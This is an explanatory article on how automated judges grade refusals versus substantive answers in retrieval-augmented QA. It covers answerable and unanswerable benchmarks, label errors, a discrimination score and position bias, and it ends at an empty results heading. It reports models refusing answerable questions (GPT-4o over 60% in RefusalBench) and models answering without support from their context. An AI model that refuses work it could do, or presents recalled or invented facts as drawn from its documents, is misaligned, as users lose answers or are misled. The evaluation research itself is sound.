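# Can Automated Judges Tell a Valid Refusal from a Substantive Answer? Tests on Answerable and Unanswerable Questions

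## What counts as a valid refusal, and what the judge has to decide

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks out passages that look relevant to a question, and a language model writes a response from the question and those passages, called the context. The model should answer when the context contains the answer and otherwise say that it cannot, which is called a refusal (some papers call it abstention or deflection). Other language models, called judges, now do much of the grading of these systems, and the grade a refusal deserves depends on whether the context contains the answer.

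The benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two nearly identical contexts. One question asks in which year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. Both contexts are the same short passage about private schooling and related Supreme Court cases, except that the opening sentence of one mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852" and the other leaves out the state and the year. A system that responds "I don't know" is wrong if its passage includes the date and correct if it does not. The response is worded the same in both cases, so nobody can grade it from the wording alone.

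The response "1852" is true whichever passage the model received, but only one of the passages supports it. A user who relies on the system to report what its documents contain cannot tell whether the model found a fact in them or recalled it from memory.

### The four outcomes

Two facts place a response: whether the context contains enough to answer the question, and whether the response refuses or answers.

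| | Response refuses | Response answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Context contains the answer** | Invalid refusal | Warranted answer |
| **Context lacks the answer** | Valid refusal | Unwarranted answer |

Zhang and colleagues call the invalid refusal "over-abstention" and the unwarranted answer "over-answering". Any response that gives an answer, right or wrong, is a substantive response, and "warranted" means only that the system was right to attempt one. In their tests, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B chose correctly between answering and refusing, with both versions of the context, on 69.9% of examples. It both chose correctly and gave the correct answer on only 57.6%. Most of that gap came from passages with deliberately false facts, where the answer counted as correct is the false one in the passage.

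Most of the 39 open models in the study, the newest from April 2026, answered when they should have refused more often than they refused when they should have answered. Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode on gave an answer 56.6% of the time when the context lacked one, and refused only 2.1% of the time when the context had it. A judge of such systems will therefore have to assess many more unwarranted answers than invalid refusals.

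The difficult contexts are relevant to the question but don't contain enough information to answer it. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, warns that a plausible answer without supporting text can lead to compliance violations. The model's training mixture includes 17,795 examples of such contexts, 22% of the total, built from real banking conversations. Each pairs a customer's query with a relevant but insufficient passage, and the target response is "I don't know".

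### Refusals for other reasons

Language models refuse for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with retrieved passages. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) group these reasons under the query (including a context too thin to answer it), the model's own knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) distinguish more simply between requests a model cannot fulfil and requests it should not, and they complain that existing classifications mostly cover the "should not" side. Validity as the table defines it belongs to the "cannot" side, because whether a system should explain how to build a bomb does not depend on whether the search step found instructions.

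The same model can give both kinds of refusal to the same question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, with various documents attached or none. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one question as inappropriate and unsafe. With randomly chosen documents about gardens, it declined the same question because the documents did not mention the subject. Both responses are harmless, but only the second is a claim about the context. A language model that sorted the responses by type, including the reason for any refusal, agreed with human annotators 85% of the time, so the distinction is usable but not always clear.

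A model can also say "I don't know" when it has been given no context. That refusal concerns what the model learned in training, and nobody can check it against a passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, tests the two situations separately. In the first, the study presents each question with five passages of varying quality and requires an explicit choice between "answer" and "abstain". In the second, a closed-book condition, it provides no passages.

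Finally, the judge itself may decline to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compared 25 judges and recorded such declines separately from unreadable output. On a task of choosing the more relevant of two passages, Claude Sonnet declined in 24.7% of its attempts and produced unreadable output in another 22.4%. Nearly all the other judges never declined. Scoring these declines as wrong verdicts would mistake a failure to answer for a misreading of the passages.

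### Valid for the context shown

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency in a way that needs no answer key. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

Their examples show that a small addition can make a context sufficient to answer a question. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

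The definition deliberately allows for a context that is wrong. If the Massachusetts passage gave the year as 1862, it would still suffice, and a refusal would still be invalid. Zhang and colleagues follow the same rule in the part of their benchmark that uses false facts. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* instead replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one, shuffles that passage among four that contain no answer, and counts refusal as the right response, although the definition would make that refusal invalid.

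Joren and colleagues' rule is more workable for grading against the context. The four other passages contain no competing answer, so under the other rule a judge would mostly have to detect the swap from its own knowledge of the world, and it would then no longer be grading against the documents.

The test for validity also covers only the passages that the search step returned. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that a poor retriever may miss a relevant document. A model that then refuses is faithful to its context even though the document collection holds the answer, but the user, who has no control over what the search returns, still gets no answer. A high rate of valid refusals can therefore come from a faithful model paired with a poor retriever, and a judge that sees only the retrieved passages cannot detect this.

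The reverse case, a response that is true but unsupported, is common. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Models recalled some of these answers from training. Partial information in the context helped with others, since models still gave correct answers after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without any documents. Zhang and colleagues call it "leakage" when a model gives the reference answer despite an insufficient context. Their five Llama models answered in 36.4% of cases with insufficient context and gave the reference answer in 14.7%, so about two in five of the unwarranted answers matched the reference. This probably understates how often the models were factually correct, because a quarter of the test sets use deliberately false reference answers and count a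 correctly recalled fact as a mistake.

Researchers disagree on whether such answers are a fault. Joren and colleagues would let an ideal system combine the context with its own knowledge and refuse only when the two together are not enough. Zhang and colleagues instruct their models to use the context alone and count everything else as an error. Tests of judges use the stricter rule. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, treat the context as the gold-standard source of knowledge and expect a refusal when it lacks the relevant information. This rule suits a bank or a hospital, whose documents may be newer than the model's training data, better than it suits a general assistant. A judge must therefore be told which rule applies before it can grade any answers.

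### What the judge has to do

Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a judge as a model that is given one or two pieces of text, with an instruction about what to decide, and returns a label from a small fixed set. Grading one response alone is pointwise judging, and choosing the better of two is pairwise judging. A reward model is a judge trained to give each response a numerical score, often for use in training other models.

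Separate pointwise scores don't always determine which of two responses is better, because one can be more relevant but less faithful to the context. Xu and colleagues therefore put the criteria in order. Their judge first checks whether a refusal is appropriate. It compares faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness only when both responses are substantive. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, tests each step.

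To get that opening step right, a judge must do three things:

1. recognise that a response refuses;
2. decide whether the context suffices;
3. rank the response accordingly.

Many refusals are hard to recognize because they also offer an answer. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, where a model writes that it cannot answer and then suggests a possible answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser observed Qwen-2.5-7B writing that the documents lacked the information and then supplying it anyway.

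Researchers define refusal differently. Zhang and colleagues require their judge to treat a concrete answer as an answer even when it follows a disclaimer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, uses a judge prompt that counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, so its judge could classify the same hedged guess as a refusal. When researchers compare judges with people, some of the judges' apparent mistakes will be disagreements about what counts as a refusal.

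Many grading prompts ask the judge only to recognize a refusal. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company search systems, the judge receives a context that the researchers already know lacks the answer, and it only has to say whether the response is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues explicitly instruct their judge not to consider whether the context supports the answer. This is sensible because the researchers settled that point when they built the data. But a judge's high score on this task is no evidence that it could have worked out for itself whether the context was sufficient.

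Deciding whether the context is sufficient to answer a question takes careful reading, as Bob and Ali show. Joren and colleagues tested this step alone on 115 deliberately hard pairs of question and context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs when its prompt included a worked example and on 87% without one. Checking only whether the known answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 81%. With so few pairs, the 93% could easily be off by five points either way. The task was also easier than full judging in one respect, because the model saw no response that might sway it.

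A judge can read everything correctly and still rank the responses wrongly. It has to place a one-line valid refusal above a fluent, detailed, unwarranted answer, then reverse that preference when the context makes the question answerable. A judge that mainly rewards helpfulness will tend to favour the answer in both cases. One that checks only for unsupported claims may favour the refusal in both, because a bare refusal makes hardly any claims.

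### Where a judge's errors go

Developers use judges to choose between systems. Xu and colleagues describe A/B tests that compare versions with different models, search steps or ways of preparing the documents. If the judge prefers answers to refusals regardless of the context, the team will tend to ship the version that makes things up. When the versions use different search steps, one may validly refuse because it received poor passages, while the other properly answers from better ones. Both models behaved well, so a rule about refusal validity can't be used to determine which system is better. The team has to decide whether it is grading the model or the whole service.

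When a judge's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained model becomes more likely to give the kinds of responses the judge scores highly. Zhang and colleagues show how strongly models can respond to rewards by training three models with this method. When the context was insufficient, a refusal earned +1 and any answer −1. When it was sufficient, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. The researchers then varied the share of training examples with sufficient contexts.

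When Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on insufficient contexts, it refused between 62% and 85% of answerable questions, depending on the test set. When it was trained only on sufficient contexts, it answered more than 99% of the unanswerable questions. Training on an even mix of the two worked far better. On questions that require several facts, the model then over-answered 17.8% of the time and refused invalidly 13.6% of the time.

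A judge that always favours answering would push a model towards the same extreme as training on sufficient contexts alone, and probably harder, because it would also penalise valid refusals, which such training never includes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary training already does something similar, because rewards for correct answers often treat an appropriate refusal as a wrong answer. In their experiment, unlike in ordinary training, the researchers knew in advance which contexts were sufficient. A judge that grades responses to real searches has to work that out from the passages every time.

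## How answerable and unanswerable questions are used to test a judge

Researchers test whether a judge handles refusals correctly by showing it a question, a context and two responses, one a refusal and the other a substantive answer. Which response is right depends on whether the context contains the answer, so mistakes in labeling questions as answerable or unanswerable make the test less reliable.

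Ordinary question-answering datasets contain plenty of answerable questions, but researchers usually have to create the unanswerable ones. Careless methods leave clues that let a model get the right result without looking for evidence.

### Questions written to have no answer

The standard early example is SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that tests question-answering systems and predates language-model judges by several years. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write questions that a given paragraph could not answer. They added 53,775 of these to an existing set of answerable questions about the same paragraphs.

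Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, but a careless reader may well answer with the name of the Act.

These two rules make the items much harder. The researchers also trained the same systems on unanswerable questions generated automatically, either by attaching a question to a different paragraph of the same article or by swapping words in the question. The best score on those sets was at least 15 points higher than the best on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the wrong answers that people and systems gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted answers.

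To check the set, other crowdworkers answered every question in the development and test portions, with about five answers per question. On the test portion, their majority answers scored 89.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Rajpurkar and colleagues also inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that seven had an answer in the paragraph.

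### Contexts edited to remove the answer

Researchers can make an answerable question unanswerable by removing the evidence from its context, instead of writing a new question. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o go through each context sentence by sentence, deleting or replacing every sentence that mentioned the answer and leaving the others unchanged. In one resulting item, the question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009. The context still gives both percentages, but for 2015.

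The method produced about 2,400 unanswerable items from ten existing datasets. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the edited contexts, and then three crowdworkers voted on each item. The paper reports agreement above 98%, but describes it in one place as agreement among the workers and in another as agreement with them. Neither kind of agreement gives an exact error rate, because all three workers can miss the same clue left in a context.

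The question-answering systems' scores suggest that some clues to the answers may have survived the editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, correctly declined 83% of the edited items from a biomedical dataset but only 23% of those from SearchQA, whose contexts consist of web search results. None of the 18 models that Ming and colleagues tested scored above 25% on SearchQA. They take this to mean that SearchQA is harder. But search results tend to repeat the same fact in different words, so an edit could also have missed a copy of it, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Whether clues survived matters for judges because ContextualJudgeBench, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, takes its unanswerable questions from FaithEval.

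### Controlled changes of several kinds

A missing fact is only one reason for a context to fall short. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 176 recipes for spoiling an answerable item, in six categories:

- ambiguity, such as a name that could refer to two things;
- contradiction between facts in the context;
- missing information;
- a false premise in the question;
- a mismatch in the level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the context gives two people's salaries;
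- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle.

Each category has three levels of severity. The system should refuse at the two higher levels but still answer at the lowest, where the change adds a complication that a competent reader can resolve.

That lowest level is the most useful part of the design for testing judges. A judge that has learned that odd-looking contexts usually go with refusals would do well on ordinary edited items, because editing often leaves the text slightly odd, but it would fail on items that look odd and remain answerable. The study's question-answering systems show how large this failure can be. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

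Muhamed and colleagues built each of two benchmarks from 100 questions that leading models already answered correctly, so a failure on an altered version probably comes from the alteration. Four models wrote the altered items, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. This produced 1,600 items with a single document and 1,506 with several. One expert then checked 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items. Items based on ambiguity had the lowest pass rate in both sets.

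Unanimous approval by four models is a less strict test than it sounds. When Amazon's Nova-Pro wrote the multi-document items, it approved 99% of them, while Claude 4 Sonnet approved 38%. On the single-document set, GPT-4o and Nova-Pro approved nearly every item, whichever model wrote it, so unanimity there depended mostly on the two stricter models.

The study also reports very low agreement between checkers, with kappa as low as 0.061, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. This is partly an artefact, because kappa falls towards zero when one verdict is rare, even if the raters mostly agree, and the lenient checkers rarely rejected anything. The approval rates are better evidence that the models applied different standards.

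### When people disagree about sufficiency

People can dispute the labels of some items. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate sufficiency automatically, after it had matched human labels on 93% of their 115 difficult pairs. They prompted the model to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any hidden assumptions or arithmetic, and to answer them before giving a label. According to the published figures, it made four mistakes in each direction, so it had no obvious bias towards either label, which is useful when sorting test items.

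The rater disagrees far more often with some benchmarks. *MuSiQue* (2021) is a dataset of questions that require several facts, made by chaining simpler questions. Joren and colleagues took 500 items from its answerable portion, and the rater marked 55.4% of them as insufficient. Raising the context limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) made almost no difference, so cutting contexts short doesn't explain this result.

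Either many of the benchmark's labels are wrong or the rater fails on long chains of reasoning, and the rater's failures are probably a large part of the problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about half of the supposedly insufficient items correctly. It may have known some of those answers already, but Joren and colleagues also list cases where the rater rejected a context because the reasoning took too many steps. In one case, the question is how many cyclists have won all three of the women's grand tours in the same year, and the reader has to cross-check lists of events against lists of winners. Whether that context is "sufficient" depends on how much work a reader can reasonably be expected to do.

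Yes/no questions raise a different problem, because people disagree about how to interpret a passage that doesn't state the answer. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) had annotators reread questions that existing datasets had labelled "yes" or "no". They marked 9% of the questions from one dataset and 13% from another as unanswerable. One question was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and its passage discusses the games without mentioning Australia. A reader could take that omission as a "no" or decide that the passage doesn't address the question.

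Researchers' rules for when a question is answerable also conflict. In one example, the question is what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because it gives an answer for whichever Mia the user meant. Muhamed and colleagues treat a very similar case as requiring a refusal. They took a question about when the East India Company gained control of India, changed the name to "the company", and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the context. A judge that follows one rule will lose marks on a test built on the other.

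Even the original version of that item is debatable. Its context, as printed, says that the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611", and the benchmark accepts 1611 as the year it took control. A strict judge could reasonably prefer a refusal, because gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control.

Errors like these limit the score an accurate judge can reach. If 7% of the items labelled unanswerable do have an answer, as in the SQuAD 2.0 sample, a judge that reads every context perfectly will score 93% on them. A judge that scores 97% may share the labellers' mistakes rather than read better. Differences between judges near that limit therefore mean little until someone has rechecked the disputed items.

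### Scoring a judge that ignores the context

A judge can be scored by the percentage of pairs on which it prefers the correct response. But it can score well on one kind of question just by always preferring refusals or always preferring answers.

Suppose a judge prefers the refusal with probability r, and r is the same whether or not the context contains the answer. This is a context-blind judge. On unanswerable questions the refusal is the right choice, so its expected accuracy is r. On answerable questions the substantive response is right, so its accuracy is 1 − r. The two always add up to 1:

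(1 − r) + r = 1

A judge that picks the refusal 10% of the time scores 90% on answerable questions and 10% on unanswerable ones. Changing how often it picks the refusal raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two still add up to 100%.

Anything above that total has to come from the context. The discrimination score measures the excess:

discrimination score = accuracy on answerable questions + accuracy on unanswerable questions − 100

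A perfect judge scores 100, a judge that ignores the context scores 0, and a judge that prefers refusals only when the context contains the answer scores −100.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J, and medical researchers have long used it to assess diagnostic tests. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing language-model judges by Youden's J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two accuracies. The two measures rank judges in the same order.

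Their argument starts from what a team does with a judge, which is usually to compare systems. Suppose a judge grades single responses and has to flag unwarranted answers. It correctly flags some share of them (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags some share of the other responses (the false-positive rate). If a fraction x of a system's responses are unwarranted answers, the judge will report

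true-positive rate × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

When two systems have different true fractions, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If one system gives unwarranted answers 30% of the time and another 10%, a judge with a J of 0.5 will report a gap of 10 points instead of 20, and a judge with a J of zero will report no gap, however many responses it grades.

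Plain accuracy can hide this completely when a test contains more of one kind of question. Imagine 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones:

| Judge | Answerable (80) | Unanswerable (20) | All 100 | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always prefers the substantive response | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| B: reads the context, with some mistakes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60 |

Both judges get 80 pairs right, but only judge B would ever reward a valid refusal. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the plain average would be 50% for judge A and 80% for judge B.

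*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to judge A, though the test was about legal conclusions rather than refusals. Ministral-8B, a small open model, judged answers to yes/no questions about US housing law. It preferred "yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and on 0.3% of the others. Its discrimination score, calculated the same way as before, is 0.3, although its overall accuracy of 54.2% suggests a little skill.

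A pairwise test of refusals needs both accuracies as much as a pointwise one does. Collot and colleagues say that ordinary accuracy is adequate for pairwise judging because the labels are naturally balanced. That is true of position, since a researcher can put the right response first half of the time, but shuffling the order doesn't change how often the refusal is the right choice.

Label errors affect the discrimination score in a fairly simple way. Let p be the share of wrong labels among the "answerable" items and q the share among the "unanswerable" ones. If the judge behaves on the mislabelled items as it does on others of their true kind, its measured score is

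(1 − p − q) × its true score

With p at 13% and q at 7%, roughly the rates found in the two rechecks above, a perfect judge would score 80 and a judge with a true score of 50 would score 40. Random label errors therefore lower the scores of good judges but don't raise the score of a context-blind judge, which would still be zero. Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem, because a judge can make the same errors.

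### Consistent accuracy and the order of the responses

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. Xu and colleagues therefore run every pair twice, once with the right response first and once with it second. Their main measure, consistent accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response both times.

This changes the arithmetic for a context-blind judge. Each pair now has three possible outcomes: the judge prefers the refusal in both orders, prefers the substantive response in both orders, or gives a verdict that depends on the order. Call the share of order-dependent verdicts d. Only the first outcome counts as correct on an unanswerable question, and only the second on an answerable one. Since the three shares add up to 1, and a context-blind judge has the same shares on both kinds of question, its two consistent accuracies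 add up to

1 − d

Its discrimination score is therefore the negative of its share of order-dependent verdicts. A judge that flips a coin picks the refusal in both orders on 25% of pairs and the substantive response in both orders on another 25%. The remaining half are order-dependent, so its score is 25 + 25 − 100 = −50. A judge that always picks whichever response comes first scores −100, although it doesn't favor the wrong response.

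So a context-blind judge can't exceed zero, apart from luck, and a score clearly above zero shows that the context affected the verdicts. A score at or below zero is harder to interpret. Take a balanced test and two more judges:

- Judge C always prefers the substantive response. Its consistent accuracy is 100% on answerable questions and 0% on unanswerable ones.
- Judge D picks the right response in both orders on half of the pairs of each kind. On the rest, its verdict depends on the order. Its consistent accuracy is 50% on both.

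Judges C and D both average 50% and have a discrimination score of zero. But unlike judge C, which ignores the context, judge D clearly uses it, because it is never wrong in both orders.

Averaging the two runs separates judges C and D. An order-dependent verdict is right in exactly one of the two runs, so it counts as half correct in average accuracy and as incorrect in consistent accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore consistent accuracy plus half the share of order-dependent verdicts. Judge D rises to 75% on both kinds of question, which gives it a discrimination score of 50, while judge C's score stays at zero.

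Readers can often make this correction from published results. Xu and colleagues define an "optimistic accuracy", which counts a pair as correct if the judge is right in at least one run. Subtracting consistent accuracy from it gives the share of order-dependent verdicts. The correction needs separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions, because a judge's verdicts may depend on order more for one kind than the other.

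Consistent accuracy is still a sensible main measure for someone who wants to rely on individual verdicts, since a verdict that depends on the order of the answers is useless to them. It is less suitable for testing whether a judge understands refusals, because it also depends on how well the judge resists position effects.

### Chance levels and margins of error

A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its choice. The response with the higher score wins, which means random scores pick the right one half of the time. Franzone and colleagues therefore compare their models with a chance level of 50%, while a judge that guesses at random gets 25% on consistent accuracy.

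A consistent accuracy of 40% can therefore be better or worse than a reward model's 55%. Suppose a pairwise judge has a consistent accuracy of 40% and gives order-dependent verdicts on 10% of pairs. Its average accuracy over the two runs is 45%, which is worse than guessing. If a second judge has the same consistent accuracy but gives order-dependent verdicts on half of the pairs, its average accuracy is 65%, and most of its mistakes come from position bias.

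Rescaling both scores so that chance equals zero wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't show how often the order changed the verdict. The fairest comparison is between the reward model's accuracy and the pairwise judge's average accuracy over both orders.

Small tests add uncertainty to all of these figures. ContextualJudgeBench has 250 pairs with answerable questions and 250 with unanswerable ones. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error with 250 pairs is

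1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 250) ≈ 6.2 percentage points

The margin of error falls to about 5.4 points for an accuracy near 25% or 75%, and to 3.7 for one near 90%. The discrimination score combines two accuracies, so its margin is wider. When both accuracies are near 50%, the score's margin is about 8.8 points either way, so a judge that scores 5 on such a test could easily be context-blind.

These margins account only for chance in which questions were selected for the test, not for wrong labels or the effect of wording the judge's prompt differently. Each margin also applies to a single judge. When two judges are tested on the same 250 pairs, counting the pairs that only one of them gets right usually gives a more precise comparison than checking whether their margins overlap.

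The simple formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. It gives a judge that gets all 250 pairs right a margin of zero, which can't be correct. Franzone and colleagues avoid this by using Wilson intervals, which give a range of 98.5% to 100% for the same result. Their own test set has 156 pairs covering several kinds of fault, so at an accuracy near 50% the margin is about eight points for the full set and wider for refusals alone.

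### Why a test needs both kinds of question

If a test contains only unanswerable questions, the refusal is always right, so a judge can score 100% by always preferring refusals, without reading the context. Adding harder unanswerable questions doesn't help, because this judge prefers the refusal whatever the question is. Similarly, a test with only answerable questions rewards a judge that never accepts a refusal. Several published tests are one-sided in this way, and a judge can score high on one of them while having a discrimination score of zero.

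Earlier question-answering research had the same problem. On SQuAD 2.0, a system that refuses every question scores 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 66.3, only 17.4 points higher.

One version of *MuSiQue* uses a stricter scoring rule. It pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, and a system gets no points for a pair if it misjudges whether the context is sufficient for either question. A system that always refuses or always answers therefore scores zero.

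Under the same rule, a judge would have to prefer the right response on both items in a pair. A judge that ignored the context and chose the refusal at random with probability r, independently each time, would succeed with probability r × (1 − r), which is at most 25%. If the judge also had to be right in both orders of presentation, coin-flipping would succeed on one pair in sixteen.

A test that includes both kinds of question can still mislead if they come from different sources. In ContextualJudgeBench, the answerable questions come from one dataset, with contexts averaging 1,444 tokens, and the unanswerable ones come from another, with contexts averaging 418. A judge that favoured refusals whenever the context was short would get a positive discrimination score there without checking for any evidence. Nobody has shown that judges do this, but the design can't rule it out. The derivation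 above guarantees only that a positive score comes from some difference between the two groups of items, which could be length, subject or style.

Response length can be similarly misleading. Some reward models score a response by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token usually lowers the total, which favors short responses, and refusals are often short. Franzone and colleagues identify this as a serious confounder in their legal data. Xu and colleagues largely avoid it by matching lengths. Their correct and incorrect responses average 64 and 63 tokens on unanswerable questions, and 108 and 95 on answerable ones.

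The best-controlled comparison uses the same question twice, once with a passage that contains the evidence and once with a passage that lacks it, and gives the judge the same two responses each time. The question about school attendance in Massachusetts would work well, with "1852" and "I don't know" as the responses. The judge's general tendency to favor refusals, the difficulty of the question and the wording of the responses would be the same in both cases. If the judge gives stable verdicts when nothing changes, a change of verdict could come only from the change in the passage.

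Given such a pair of contexts, a judge can prefer the refusal both times, prefer the answer both times, switch in the right direction, or switch in the wrong one. The discrimination score is the percentage of questions on which the judge switches in the right direction minus the percentage on which it switches in the wrong one. Questions on which the judge makes the same choice both times add nothing to the score, even when one of the two verdicts is correct.

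The score is also usually more precise than one from unrelated sets of questions. Suppose a judge switches correctly on 20% of 250 questions, switches wrongly on 5%, prefers the answer both times on 60%, and prefers the refusal both times on 15%. Its discrimination score is 15, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points. If the same accuracies (80% and 35%) came from two unrelated sets of 250 questions, the margin would be about 7.7 points.

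LegalRewardBench, a benchmark by Franzone and colleagues, comes close to this design. It uses 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The answerable version of each context contains the supporting passage and nine distractors. The unanswerable version contains ten distractors, and the researchers also exclude other passages from the same section of the source in case one of them contains the answer. They choose distractors at random or with one of two search methods, so that some contexts look much more relevant than others.

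The responses and the topic of the passages also vary along with the evidence. Four models wrote new responses for every version of the context, so the judge doesn't choose between the same two responses with and without the evidence. The unanswerable contexts lose the whole topic along with the supporting passage, so a judge could do well by noticing that the passages are off topic, which is especially easy with the random distractors.

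Editing a single sentence, as in FaithEval, keeps the subject the same but risks making the text awkward or leaving a clue to the answer. Researchers can check whether awkward text affects the judge by making an equally intrusive edit that keeps the answer, much as RefusalBench does at its lowest severity level. If the judge starts preferring refusals after that edit too, it is reacting to the editing.

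## ContextualJudgeBench: valid and invalid refusals paired with substantive answers

Xu and colleagues released ContextualJudgeBench in March 2025 to test how well judges grade responses written from a supplied context. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this before. The benchmark contains 2,000 pairs of responses in eight splits. In two of the splits, which have 250 pairs each, every pair consists of a refusal and a substantive response. One of these splits uses answerable questions and the other uses unanswerable ones.

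### Refusals come first

Each split tests one of four criteria, which Xu and colleagues put in this order: refusal validity, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They try to keep the two responses in a pair equal on the earlier criteria. For example, a completeness pair contains two faithful responses, one of which leaves something out. The three summarization splits contain no refusals because a user who asks for a summary normally supplies the text.

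Xu and colleagues put refusals first because they see them as a form of faithfulness. They checked the order of the last three criteria against people's ratings of 411 pairs of summaries. The summary people preferred overall was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, left out less in 89% and had less irrelevant material in 74%. These results support that order, but they can't support putting refusals first, because the pairs were all summaries.

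The order works badly when the question is answerable, one response refuses and the other gets the answer wrong. If answerability alone settles the first step, the wrong answer wins. Franzone and colleagues apply this rule in LegalRewardBench, where any attempt at a question answerable from the context beats any refusal, even if the attempt contradicts the passages. A lawyer might well prefer the needless refusal. ContextualJudgeBench avoids the problem by pairing its invalid refusals only with good answers, so a high score on it doesn't show how a judge would choose between an invalid refusal and a bad answer.

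The judge gets the same instructions for every pair, with no indication of which criterion the pair tests. It must choose A or B, preferring the more faithful response, then the more complete one, then the more concise one, and must not be influenced by order or length. The only rule about refusals is that a faithful response should decline when the context is insufficient. No rule says that a response shouldn't decline when the context is sufficient, so the judge has to infer that such a refusal is worse, either because it misdescribes the context or because it leaves the question unanswered.

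### How the researchers made the pairs

The answerable questions come from LFRQA, a dataset in which people wrote long answers from several passages. The judge should prefer the dataset's answer to a refusal written by a language model. The unanswerable questions and their edited contexts come from FaithEval, and a language model writes both the refusal and the substantive answer.

The model writes the refusals in both splits from the same prompt. Each refusal must be "convincing", explain why the context isn't enough, and name the specific missing information. Generic replies such as "I don't know" aren't allowed. One example refusal in the prompt concerns a baking question where the context covers cooking temperatures but not adjustments for high altitude. When the context does contain the answer, the model has to make up such a gap.

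A second prompt produces the unwarranted answers. It instructs the model to reason step by step and then give a specific answer, and not to reply that it doesn't know.

These refusals are far more elaborate than FaithEval requires. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, includes FaithEval and accepts the single word "unknown" as the right response to an unanswerable item.

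The published example from the answerable split asks how to add a line break in a cell in Excel for Mac. The context consists of four short passages that look like replies on a computing forum. The first recommends Control+Option+Enter and says it works in the 2011 and 2015 versions. The right response lists the shortcuts, one of them twice. The wrong response is a refusal, on the grounds that the passages lack information about macOS versions, Excel updates, user permissions and so on.

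A judge only has to find one of the shortcuts in the passages to get this pair right. It could also notice that the refusal is partly false, since the first passage names two versions of Excel. The refusal would persuade only a reader who accepts that a question about a keyboard shortcut needs a "comprehensive" answer.

The example from the unanswerable split asks how many vertical feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire sits than Lake Kanasatka. The context identifies the largest lake as Lake Winnipesaukee and gives its length, area and maximum depth of 212 feet, along with the area and location of Lake Kanasatka. It doesn't give the elevation of either lake, so a model can't calculate the difference from the context. The right response is to refuse and say that the elevations are missing.

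The wrong response also begins with the point that the elevations are "missing from the context", but it then supplies "typical" ones, 504 and 510 feet, and subtracts to get 6 feet. A judge could reject it without reading the context, because the response includes an admission that it has no evidence. The admission is probably there because the generation prompt requires reasoning before the answer. If many of the unwarranted answers contain such admissions, the unanswerable split is easier than it looks, and the results below reflect worse on the judges.

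### Results for the models of 2024 and early 2025

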